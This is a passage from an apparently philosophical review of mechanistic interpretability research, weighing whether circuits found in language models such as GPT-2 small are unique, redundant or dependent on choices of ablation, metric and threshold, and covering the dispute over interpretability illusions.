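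This would mean little if the tests could never detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts. When the researchers ran their usual tests on these six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

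The control shows that the tests can distinguish two mechanisms that use clearly separate parts, but the tests might miss a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text. The circuits also didn't separate token positions or the signals inside a component, so the frequency bands could still differ at that level.

Redundancy explains why one computation can yield many circuits. When two edges have overlapping functions, ACDC can remove either but not both, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. Most edges selected for only one condition were borderline. By a separate measure of importance, 59–84% of them ranked too low to belong to a circuit of the same size.

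Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a search might find more than one circuit for the same behaviour. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain independent pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. Their results show that the search is unstable and that several circuits are equally good. The results are compatible with independent pathways but do not establish them, and they fit best with the view that the circuits are versions of one mechanism, as the title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* implies.

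### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba". This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not how many of them are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect. Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

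In the first study, the model had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. However, their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could not indicate which capital to choose. When Yavuz replaced these activations with values from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. By the usual standards, the zeroing results alone would be good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

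The two replacements seem to give conflicting results on whether these neurons belong to the mechanism, but a realist can explain why. The neurons provide a nearly constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, so under Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability they are a background condition, like the heartbeat. This suggests that a loose criterion included the wrong parts and that a stricter one would exclude them.

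The second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model rank the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) above the correct one for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

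Flipping an answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 3 of the 10 flipped answers in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened more often when the model was unsure. Of the 15 flipped answers with a margin below 4, 13 had two such subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and presents this comparison as exploratory.

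Simple arithmetic makes the pattern less surprising. Let m be the margin before the intervention and Δ(S) the amount by which replacing the neurons in S reduces it, so S flips the answer if Δ(S) > m. Suppose that the neurons' effects add up and that none of them is negative. Then for two disjoint subsets S and T of the whole group G,

Δ(S) + Δ(T) ≤ Δ(G)

so both can flip the answer only if Δ(G) is more than twice m. This is easier when the margin is small. The effects in Yavuz's experiment did roughly add up, although the neurons together did somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects, which makes disjoint subsets possible at a slightly lower total. In Qwen, where they were rarest, the median effect of the whole group was only 1.5 times the margin, compared with 1.9 times in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma.

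So Yavuz's disjoint subsets may be different selections from one group of neurons that all push the answer in the same direction, rather than rival mechanisms. Whether a selection is enough depends on how much pushing the answer needs. The subsets also differ from circuits, since they are sets of neurons whose replacement spoils the right answer, not sets that produce it. Any claim about what is necessary applies only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected in each case. Yavuz identified the subsets from the logits, without checking what the model would write.

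### Is there one true circuit?

Some of these results suggest that stricter tests could reduce the number of circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can work in a case simple enough for a proof. Suppose that two pathways, P and Q, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and that the output is 1 if either pathway carries a 1. If an explanation only has to predict the output from the input, then P alone, Q alone, and P and Q together are all perfect explanations. Requiring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between P and Q, and so does any other preference that treats the two alike.

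The tie disappears if the explanation must also predict what happens when someone sets the value of a single pathway. If someone forces P to 1, the output is 1 whatever the input. A circuit containing only Q predicts that the output will still follow the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. A circuit containing only P fails in the same way when someone forces Q to 1. Only the circuit with both pathways predicts the output correctly in every case, so the explanation is identifiable.

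A perspectivalist could object that this test changes the phenomenon from what the system does on its own to what it does when people interfere with it. The realist has a good answer in this case, because both pathways carry the signal in every ordinary run. Interfering with them only reveals what was already happening.

Patching experiments on language models are less conclusive. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists three that activation patching requires. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the score must reflect the causal property the researchers care about, and patching must not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. GPT-2 small violates the last assumption in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, because its Backup Name Mover Heads take over when researchers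 disable the Name Movers. An explanation that predicts the result of every intervention on such a network has to include parts that contribute little when nothing is disabled.

Stricter tests also tend to make the circuit larger. In the example with P and Q, the only circuit that passes is the entire system, and in a language model the passing circuit would be nearly the entire network. If a realist accepts this large circuit as the true one, the small circuits researchers publish are incomplete descriptions of it, and there is no single correct way to choose what they leave out.

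### Is there no fact about which circuit is right?

The best evidence that there is no fact about where a circuit's boundaries lie comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges, so that the next circuit would differ. They also required each circuit to do the task with all other edges set to zero. In GPT-2 small, they found two circuits that always preferred the right name in IOI sentences. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the edges of either circuit, the rest of the network did no better than guessing.

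Chen and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backup heads, which become active only after damage. They argue that their circuits are all present and active in normal operation, so that the network has no privileged circuit for the task. They also explain why there should be many. If each edge e contributes an amount c_e to the difference between the two names, then a circuit C gives a total of roughly

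Σ c_e over all edges e in C

There are vastly more sets of edges than noticeably different total contributions, so many sets must contribute almost the same total. As long as the right name scores higher by a clear margin, small differences between totals do not change the model's answer. The proof assumes that contributions add up at least approximately.

This argument explains why many circuits can give the same answer, but it does not show that there is no fact about what the network does. In the earlier example with ten attention heads, nothing about the network made one of the 120 smallest circuits the right one, but all ten heads contributed to the output. There may be no fact about which sufficient set is *the* circuit even when there is a fact about which parts contributed.

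The full network also probably doesn't use every circuit that works alone. Setting all the other edges to zero puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters. Chen and colleagues' smallest circuit, for example, has only three edges, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Alone, the chain scores the right name above the wrong one in 86.7% of sentences. But its attention head is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right name in the intact model. In the chain, the head gets no input that directs its attention, so it presumably attends to all the words about equally and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. The score of the name that occurs twice then falls further than that of the name that occurs once, which leaves the right name with the higher score. If so, the chain performs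 the task in a way that the intact model doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also tested the three edges in the intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This drop is hard to interpret, because the edges form one chain and removing any one should already break it.

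When the researchers excluded the three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for IOI as a whole. But when they divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group without these edges. This is compatible with conditional realism. Handling both orders with one circuit is a more demanding task than handling either alone, so a realist can expect the circuit for both to have a different boundary.

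### Is the real mechanism what the circuits share?

If the circuits are versions of one mechanism, one way to find it is to keep only the edges they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried this with the copying circuits. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. The edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This larger core was also enough when they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement. In the copying task, it included many attention heads known to find and copy repeated sequences, so it looks like a mechanism for copying.

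The system with parts A, B1 and B2 shows why the strict core can fail. Its two smallest circuits, {A, B1} and {A, B2}, share only A, which cannot produce the output on its own. Redundancy makes the strict core too small, and the core shrinks as redundancy increases. This may be why the strict core did worst in the largest model.

Counting votes avoids that problem but introduces another. Suppose three of five searches keep B1 and the other two keep B2, only because they tested the parts in different orders. The majority core is then {A, B1}. It works, but its boundary excludes B2, which does exactly what B1 does. A majority core can therefore be a reliable summary of a mechanism without being the only correct one. The threshold of three out of five is also a choice, although any edge that appears in nearly every circuit is unlikely to be there by accident.

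Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for IOI, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges used by at least one circuit appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. But each circuit contained about 3% of the network's edges, so if the searches had selected edges at random, we would expect none to appear in all 20. A circuit made of only these 11 edges also ranked the right name above the wrong one more than 90% of the time. This strict core may have worked better than the one for copying partly because its test was easier. It only had to rank one name above another, whereas the copying circuits had to make the correct word more probable than every other word.

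In Yavuz's results, every two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron for nine of the 13 flipped answers with a large margin. This overlap doesn't establish a core, because the shared neuron could differ from pair to pair. Any two majorities of a committee have a member in common, for example, but there may be no member who belongs to every majority.

A core also has to be specific to the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, for six tasks in five models. When they used whole attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits for the same task were very similar. With one method of scoring components, those that occurred in at least half of the examples' circuits typically made up 88.6% of an example's circuit. But ablating the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating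 the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The shared components were mostly MLP blocks that many tasks need.

The individual neurons that recurred were, by contrast, specific to the task, but they made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. So a core made of large components may be real without being the mechanism for any particular task, and a core made of neurons may leave out most of what happens in each example. This is a problem for conditional realists who want one circuit for a whole type of behaviour, but less so for those who make claims only about individual runs.

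### When two circuits count as the same mechanism

The other possibility is that no single set of edges is the mechanism, and that we should describe the class of circuits that implement the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about evidence, namely that experiments narrow the possible explanations to a class that fits the data. If ablating a circuit changes the output, this shows that the particular ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. Anyone who claims that the class itself is what is real also needs a test of whether two circuits belong to the same class.

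Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose such a test. They call a circuit an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes, in simpler terms, how the circuit works. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Since real cases are rarely exact, they measure the distance between two interpretations as

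the greatest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other

With this definition, researchers can compare whole families of circuits and don't have to decide which member of a family is the right one.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components outside a model's circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged, and compare the internal activations of the altered versions with those of another model. If the altered versions are as similar to the other model as they are to each other, the two models probably share an interpretation. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

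They first tried this on a task with a known answer, namely deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between transformers made from different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count. For IOI, where earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. So researchers can test by experiment whether circuits belong to the same class.

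This supports a modest form of realism. The 75 copying circuits can be versions of one mechanism even though their edges differ, and a circuit that answers from a memorised table is not another version of it. But the class depends on how detailed the interpretation is. If an interpretation only lists the output for each input, every circuit with the right outputs implements it, but if it describes every operation in a circuit, only that circuit does. Sun and Toneva show that an interpretation has to specify a level of detail for their notion of equivalence to be useful, but the network does not determine that level. A conditional realist therefore has to include both the phenomenon and the level of detail in the question. For example, the different sorting programs, which score 0.43 against each other, are the same mechanism if the question is whether the model sorts, but different mechanisms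 if the question is how it sorts.

The test also cannot settle where a circuit ends. Sun and Toneva create new implementations by changing whatever lies outside the circuit, so they have to draw its boundary first. Researchers who disagree about whether B2 belongs to the circuit will also disagree about whether a version without B2 still implements the same interpretation.

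## Analytic choices: what counts as part of the question

Sun and Toneva's test for equivalent circuits requires the researcher to specify a level of detail, and a conditional realist can make that level part of the question. A circuit search requires several more choices. The researcher picks a contrast input (the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations), a kind of ablation, a metric for scoring the output, a threshold for what to keep, and a grain (the units in which to draw the circuit, such as heads, edges, token positions or learned features).

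A setting that makes the question more exact does not threaten conditional realism, because different questions can have different answers. If a setting instead belongs to the instrument, like the make of a thermometer, a realist has to explain why the result changes with it. A rough way to tell the two apart is to try to describe what the setting contributes without mentioning the search. If that description is something one could sensibly ask about the network's behaviour, the setting belongs to the question.

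### Contrast inputs and metrics

The contrast input passes this test easily. Take the indirect object identification (IOI) prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary. If the contrast input replaces both names with unrelated ones, the search is for whatever makes the model answer "Mary" rather than some name from another sentence. If it keeps both names but makes Mary the giver, the search is for whatever makes the model answer "Mary" rather than "John". Components that only register which two names are present behave the same way in the original prompt and this second contrast input, so the second circuit excludes them. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced only the repeated words in their copying prompts, so their search was for components that depend on the repetition.

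A metric can also make the question more precise. The difference between two logits measures how strongly the model favors one name over another, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares predictions for every possible next token. Some metrics differ more fundamentally, because they score different experiments.

### Removing a signal and restoring it

Noising removes a circuit's signals from a working network, whereas denoising restores them in a corrupted one. Write m(S) for the score when only the components in S carry their normal signals, N for the set of all components and ∅ for the empty set. Then

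effect of removing S = m(N) − m(N∖S)

effect of restoring S = m(S) − m(∅)

If contributions are additive, both effects equal the total contribution of S. Otherwise they can differ. In the system with parts A, B1 and B2, let the score be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Removing B1 and B2 together lowers the score from 1 to 0, but restoring only those two leaves it at 0 because A is still missing. The reverse happens when a network has two complete pathways to the same output, as with an OR gate. Removing one pathway leaves the score at 1, but restoring only that pathway raises it from 0 to 1.

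Removal therefore tests whether the rest of the network can produce the behaviour without S, and restoration tests whether S can produce it alone. A realist can accept these as two exact questions with different answers. Researchers who present a circuit as responsible for a behaviour usually want it to pass both tests. The 75 copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues passed both. Each retained at least 73% of the model's accuracy, and the model got at most 0.44% of the prompts right when the circuit was removed.

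### Settings that are harder to place

Choosing a kind of ablation is partly choosing a comparison. For example, replacing a component's activity with its average over similar sentences treats signals that are constant across those sentences as background. But an ablation also disturbs the network, and the result includes the network's reaction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect does not measure what the silenced region does by itself.

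Circuits can depend heavily on the ablation used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by replacing signals with values from a corrupted prompt. When they tested the same circuits using averages instead, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. Someone who wants to know how a model copies a word isn't asking what it would do if most of its signals were zero, so zero ablation seems to be a feature of the measuring method, not part of the question. It is less clear whether averages or values from another prompt give the better comparison.

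Thresholds are also hard to classify. "Which components account for at least 5% of the effect?" is an exact question, but there is rarely a reason to ask about 5% rather than 4%. The threshold in the pruning algorithm ACDC limits how much the output may change at a single pruning step, so it isn't a share of the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their threshold by weighing circuit size against fidelity to the full model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

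Grain can be part of the question, since someone may want to know which heads matter and not care about individual edges. Problems arise when a researcher finds a circuit at one grain and tests it at another. Many researchers test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected, so they are in effect testing a larger circuit. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, which researchers can check by looking for the same computation in smaller or larger units.

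The search algorithm and the random sample of prompts are not part of the question. If the boundary changes with either of them, a realist has to attribute the change to error or say that the evidence does not determine where the boundary is.

### Fifteen thousand specifications

Researchers usually vary these settings one at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven of them for the IOI task in GPT-2 small: the search method, ablation, contrast input, metric, threshold, prompt wording and sample of prompts. Every circuit consisted of edges, so grain did not vary. Each option came from a published implementation. Mahale committed in advance to a plan of 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 yielded a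 claim.

The share of specifications that failed to produce a circuit varied widely by metric. It was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model depends on a circuit, and 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works without the rest of the model. These two metrics correspond roughly to removal and restoration. As a result of the uneven failures, about half of the surviving specifications used comprehensiveness, although the plan gave each of the four metrics an equal share.

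A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how widely it spreads across the model's components. If n_c specifications produce statement c, and N is the total number of specifications, the chance that two of them produce different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the circuit is widely distributed and mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

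Mahale then held one setting fixed at a time and compared only specifications that agreed on it:

| Setting held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| none | 73.2% |
| metric | 59.4% |
| ablation | 70.1% |
| search method | 70.2% |
| threshold | 70.7% |
| contrast input | 70.9% |
| prompt wording | 72.3% |
| sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The choice of metric affected the conclusions most, which is somewhat reassuring for a realist, since metrics such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency score different experiments. But most of the disagreement remained. Circuit size depended mainly on the combination of ablation and contrast input, which accounted for 79% of its variation, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. A rule that standardised the ablation would therefore do little to standardise what people conclude.

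Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The two most common statements, which Mahale regards as contradictory, may describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges produced the first statement, and a sparse circuit near the output could be part of one of them. Size cannot explain all of the disagreement, because 27.5% of pairs of circuits with the same number of edges still produced different statements (27.1% when the statement mentioned only the layers).

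As a baseline, Mahale compared random circuits of the same size with each other. Their statements differed in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits were, on average, more stable than chance. The discovered circuits were more stable at every size up to 200 edges, but the random ones were more stable between 500 and 2,000 edges. A large random selection of edges touches nearly all of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks, so it almost always produces the same statement. With 5,000 edges or more, both kinds of circuit produced only one statement.

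The 73.2% figure weights every combination in the grid equally, but researchers favour some combinations over others, so it does not estimate how often two researchers would disagree in practice. It also comes from one model and one task. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on a Pythia model but has not yet run it.

### When is a claim stable enough to file?

Mahale proposes a criterion for whether a company should be able to file a claim about a circuit in the technical documentation that regulators require. Let π* be the share of specifications that produce the most common statement, and let α be the tolerated share of dissent. The claim is stable enough if

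π* ≥ 1 − α

Before computing π*, the company would have to list the settings a competent analyst could defend, cite a published source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require agreement of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The observed agreement was 41.1%, below all three thresholds. Even the vaguest kind of statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%, also below all three.

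An advantage of the criterion is that regulators do not have to decide which settings are correct. A realist can read it as a demand for replication, and a perspectivalist as a demand for claims that hold from many perspectives. But a statement can be false even if every setting produces it. Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more would satisfy the criterion, because they all produce the same statement. Vague statements also pass more easily than precise ones, and the result depends on which settings the company lists. The criterion should therefore be a minimum requirement, and a company would also have to provide evidence that the circuit is faithful and better than a random one.

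### Interchangeable circuits or unrelated ones?

Mahale's circuits do not seem to be versions of one mechanism. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, which is barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their copying circuits were interchangeable.

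One reason for the difference is that the two studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the input words, kept the method fixed and ended up with circuits that worked. Mahale also changed the method and included circuits that hardly worked. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, little better than chance, so they cannot stand in for good circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also got poor circuits when they switched to a gradient-based search like Mahale's. In every model but the smallest, the new circuits had as many edges as the old ones but recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy.

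This cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. But a low kappa means little at that level. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of sentences. Kappa is then zero, although both circuits nearly always do the task. It shows that their few mistakes fall on different sentences, which could happen even if they carried out the same computation with different amounts of noise.

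The same arithmetic applies to the copying circuits. In the four larger models they were right 88–96% of the time on average, so if their errors were unrelated they would agree about 79–92% of the time. They actually agreed 78–93% of the time. On this measure, the two studies may not conflict. The evidence that the copying circuits are interchangeable comes instead from experiments in which edges from one condition helped in the others and activations could be swapped between conditions. Mahale reports no such experiments, so the low kappa does not show that the larger IOI circuits use different mechanisms.

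### A dilemma for conditional realism

Conditional realists now have to decide which settings help to fix the phenomenon.

Suppose that every setting counts as part of the question. The question about IOI is then which edges a particular algorithm returns for GPT-2 small, given the prompts, ablation, threshold and so on. This question has one answer, but so does any question about the output of a repeatable procedure. A program that picks edges at random from a fixed seed also returns the same edges every time. In Mahale's study, holding all seven settings fixed would bring the flip rate to zero only because there would be no two specifications left to compare. Conditional realism would be true, but it would add almost nothing to the observation that computers are deterministic.

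Suppose instead that some settings do not help define the phenomenon. Two analysts can then ask the same question, choose different values for those settings and draw different boundaries. If both boundaries are correct, the boundary depends on the analyst, as strong perspectivalists say.

The realist has more ways to respond to this second side of the dilemma, because different readings do not prove that there is no right one. Mahale counts a setting as defensible if a published implementation offers it, but this shows only that the setting is available to researchers, not that it is sound. A realist can reject zero ablation because it puts the network in an unnatural state, or a fast approximation because it estimates effects inaccurately. These reasons do not depend on which circuit the realist would like to find. Rejecting such options reduces the disagreement without narrowing the question.

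Some analytic choices will probably remain arbitrary. Nothing about the IOI task favours a threshold of 5% over one of 4%, and an analyst can reasonably replace a signal with either an average or a value from another prompt. The realist can add such choices to the question or accept that the boundary is partly conventional. Either position is weaker than the claim that a behaviour, as people ordinarily describe it, has one circuit.

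### Relative facts are still facts

A realist might accept the first side of the dilemma and deny that it is a serious problem. A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference but does not depend on the driver's opinion. Similarly, a circuit could be relative to an ablation and a threshold and still be a fact about the network. Anyone using the same settings could check it, and an analyst who reported the wrong edges for those settings would be mistaken.

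This reply refutes the claim that relativity makes boundaries subjective. But conditional realists said that the boundary depends on the system and the phenomenon, and the reply adds analytic settings as a third factor. A strong perspectivalist who thinks that explainers affect boundaries only by choosing settings can accept the whole reply.

Physicists can calculate a car's speed in one frame from its speed in another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames, but nobody can calculate the circuit for one kind of ablation from the circuit for another. With such a rule, circuits from different settings would be views of a single structure, and the relativity would be harmless. Without one, researchers can still look for what stays the same. Hu and colleagues make this search a principle of their method and cite evidence that a network's algorithm can remain stable during training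 while the components that carry it out change. Mahale's results suggest that, for IOI and for searches like those in the study, the dominant layers vary too much to be what stays the same.

### How researchers talk about circuits

Interpretability researchers often write as if each task had one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite phrases such as "the IOI circuit" and "the induction circuit", and warn that researchers who treat one circuit as *the* circuit may overlook others that are just as valid. "The IOI circuit" is often just a name for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published, used without implying that no other circuit exists. It becomes a substantive claim when someone uses it to rule out components, for instance by arguing that a component does nothing for IOI because it is not in the circuit.

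Researchers are more cautious when they define their terms. Bayat Makou and colleagues give an operational definition, in which what counts as a circuit depends on the method used to find it. In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a strict version of this idea, that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Hu and colleagues cite Bridgman for the milder point that measurements are not neutral.

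Taken strictly, operational definitions lead back to the first side of the dilemma. If temperature were just whatever a given kind of thermometer measures, a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer would measure different things, and neither could correct the other. Likewise, two circuit-finding algorithms could never disagree. Researchers do not treat circuits this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, compare circuits from two algorithms, treat edges that appear in only one search as noise, and conclude that many circuits share one mechanism. They use the operational definition to say what they measured, but they reason like realists about the mechanism behind it. This is sensible provided that they test the inference from circuit to mechanism, as they did with their transfer experiments.

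### Pathways that only interventions activate

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) started a dispute about one of these inferences when they argued, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that an intervention can succeed by a route the network does not normally use. They studied distributed alignment search, a method that looks for directions in a network's activations rather than whole components. Patching along a direction changes only the part of the activation that lies along it. If this changes the output as predicted, researchers may conclude that the direction carries the information they were looking for.

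A tiny network that both sides discuss shows what can go wrong. It takes a number x and copies it into two of its three hidden units, so that the units H1, H2 and H3 have the values (x, 0, x). The output is

2·H2 + H3

which equals x. H1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. H2 could affect the output but is always 0. Now run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally. This adds 2 to each of them. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet H3, which normally carries the input to the output, still has the value 1. The patch has used the variation in H1 to switch on H2, a dormant pathway.

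Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be the same effect in GPT-2 small, and called it an interpretability illusion. A direction in one MLP block seemed to record which of the two names in an IOI sentence came first, although Wang and colleagues had found that the block as a whole contributes little to the task. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues patched only along the part of the direction that can influence the block's output. They found such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the directions do not reflect anything the block has learned.

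Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They see these cases as facts about the geometry of a network's representations, which a good method should be able to discover. They also object that the test can label a correct explanation an illusion. In the tiny network, patching H3 alone changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching only the part of H3's direction that can influence the output gives 1.8, so H3 would count as an illusion too.

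The figure is 1.8 only because the restricted direction is shorter than one unit. Scaled to length 1, it gives the full 5. But the restricted version of the misleading direction also gives 5 with scaling, and without scaling it gives 2.6, a better result than H3's. The test fails to pick out the misleading direction in this network with or without scaling, so the objection holds for this example. It is weaker for a real MLP block, whose output has hundreds of dimensions rather than one.

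Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in the MLP blocks changed the model's answer as predicted at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logits moved, but logits can move a lot without changing the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might not work for others.

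Later work has made the disagreement easier to settle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the reply, hold that whether such departures are harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

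Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and they could be switched off to see which interventions depended on them. Distributed alignment search often worked through these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes came mainly through them, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its natural range.

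In unmodified models, the problem seems to be rarer. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons' activity to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on activity outside that range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was barred from using the direction the model normally relies on. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on out-of-range activity. However, the check can miss unnatural activity. It caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unnatural.

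These experiments illustrate the realist's point about relative facts. The researchers could switch off a planted pathway to establish whether an intervention had worked through it, and the relevance of that fact depends on the claim. A dormant pathway is not part of the mechanism the model ordinarily uses to answer, but it matters to someone who only wants to control the model's output.

One part of the dispute does not go away so easily. The tiny network can also be described by the sum and the difference of H1 and H2. Both equal x on every ordinary run, and since 2·H2 is the sum minus the difference, the output is

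(H1 + H2) − (H1 − H2) + H3 = x − x + x

In these terms nothing is dormant. The sum always carries the input, the difference cancels it, and the patch changes the sum from 1 to 5 while leaving the difference at 1. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and admit that a true explanation is hard to define. They consider cancellation less likely in a language model, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. They also assume that heads and MLP blocks are the right units for an explanation, and say that without this assumption it would be much harder to call the directions illusory.

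## Privileged units: arguments for one correct decomposition

Makelov and colleagues' judgment that a pathway is dormant depends on which units one uses to describe the network. A realist who wants to keep that judgment has to show that some units are privileged, meaning that facts about the network make them the right ones, whatever vocabulary a researcher uses.

### What the architecture settles

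The architecture privileges some units. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns two neurons with the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). The same neurons can also be described by their sum, 0, and their difference, 2. Applying ReLU to those numbers would change neither, and converting back would give (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The two descriptions are interchangeable until the nonlinear step, which the network applies to the neurons rather than to their sums and differences.

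Other units are not privileged in this way. An attention head in GPT-2 computes where to attend by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding up the products. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves the total unchanged, so nothing in the head singles out the individual entries. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) connects this symmetry to quantities that stay constant in an idealised version of training.

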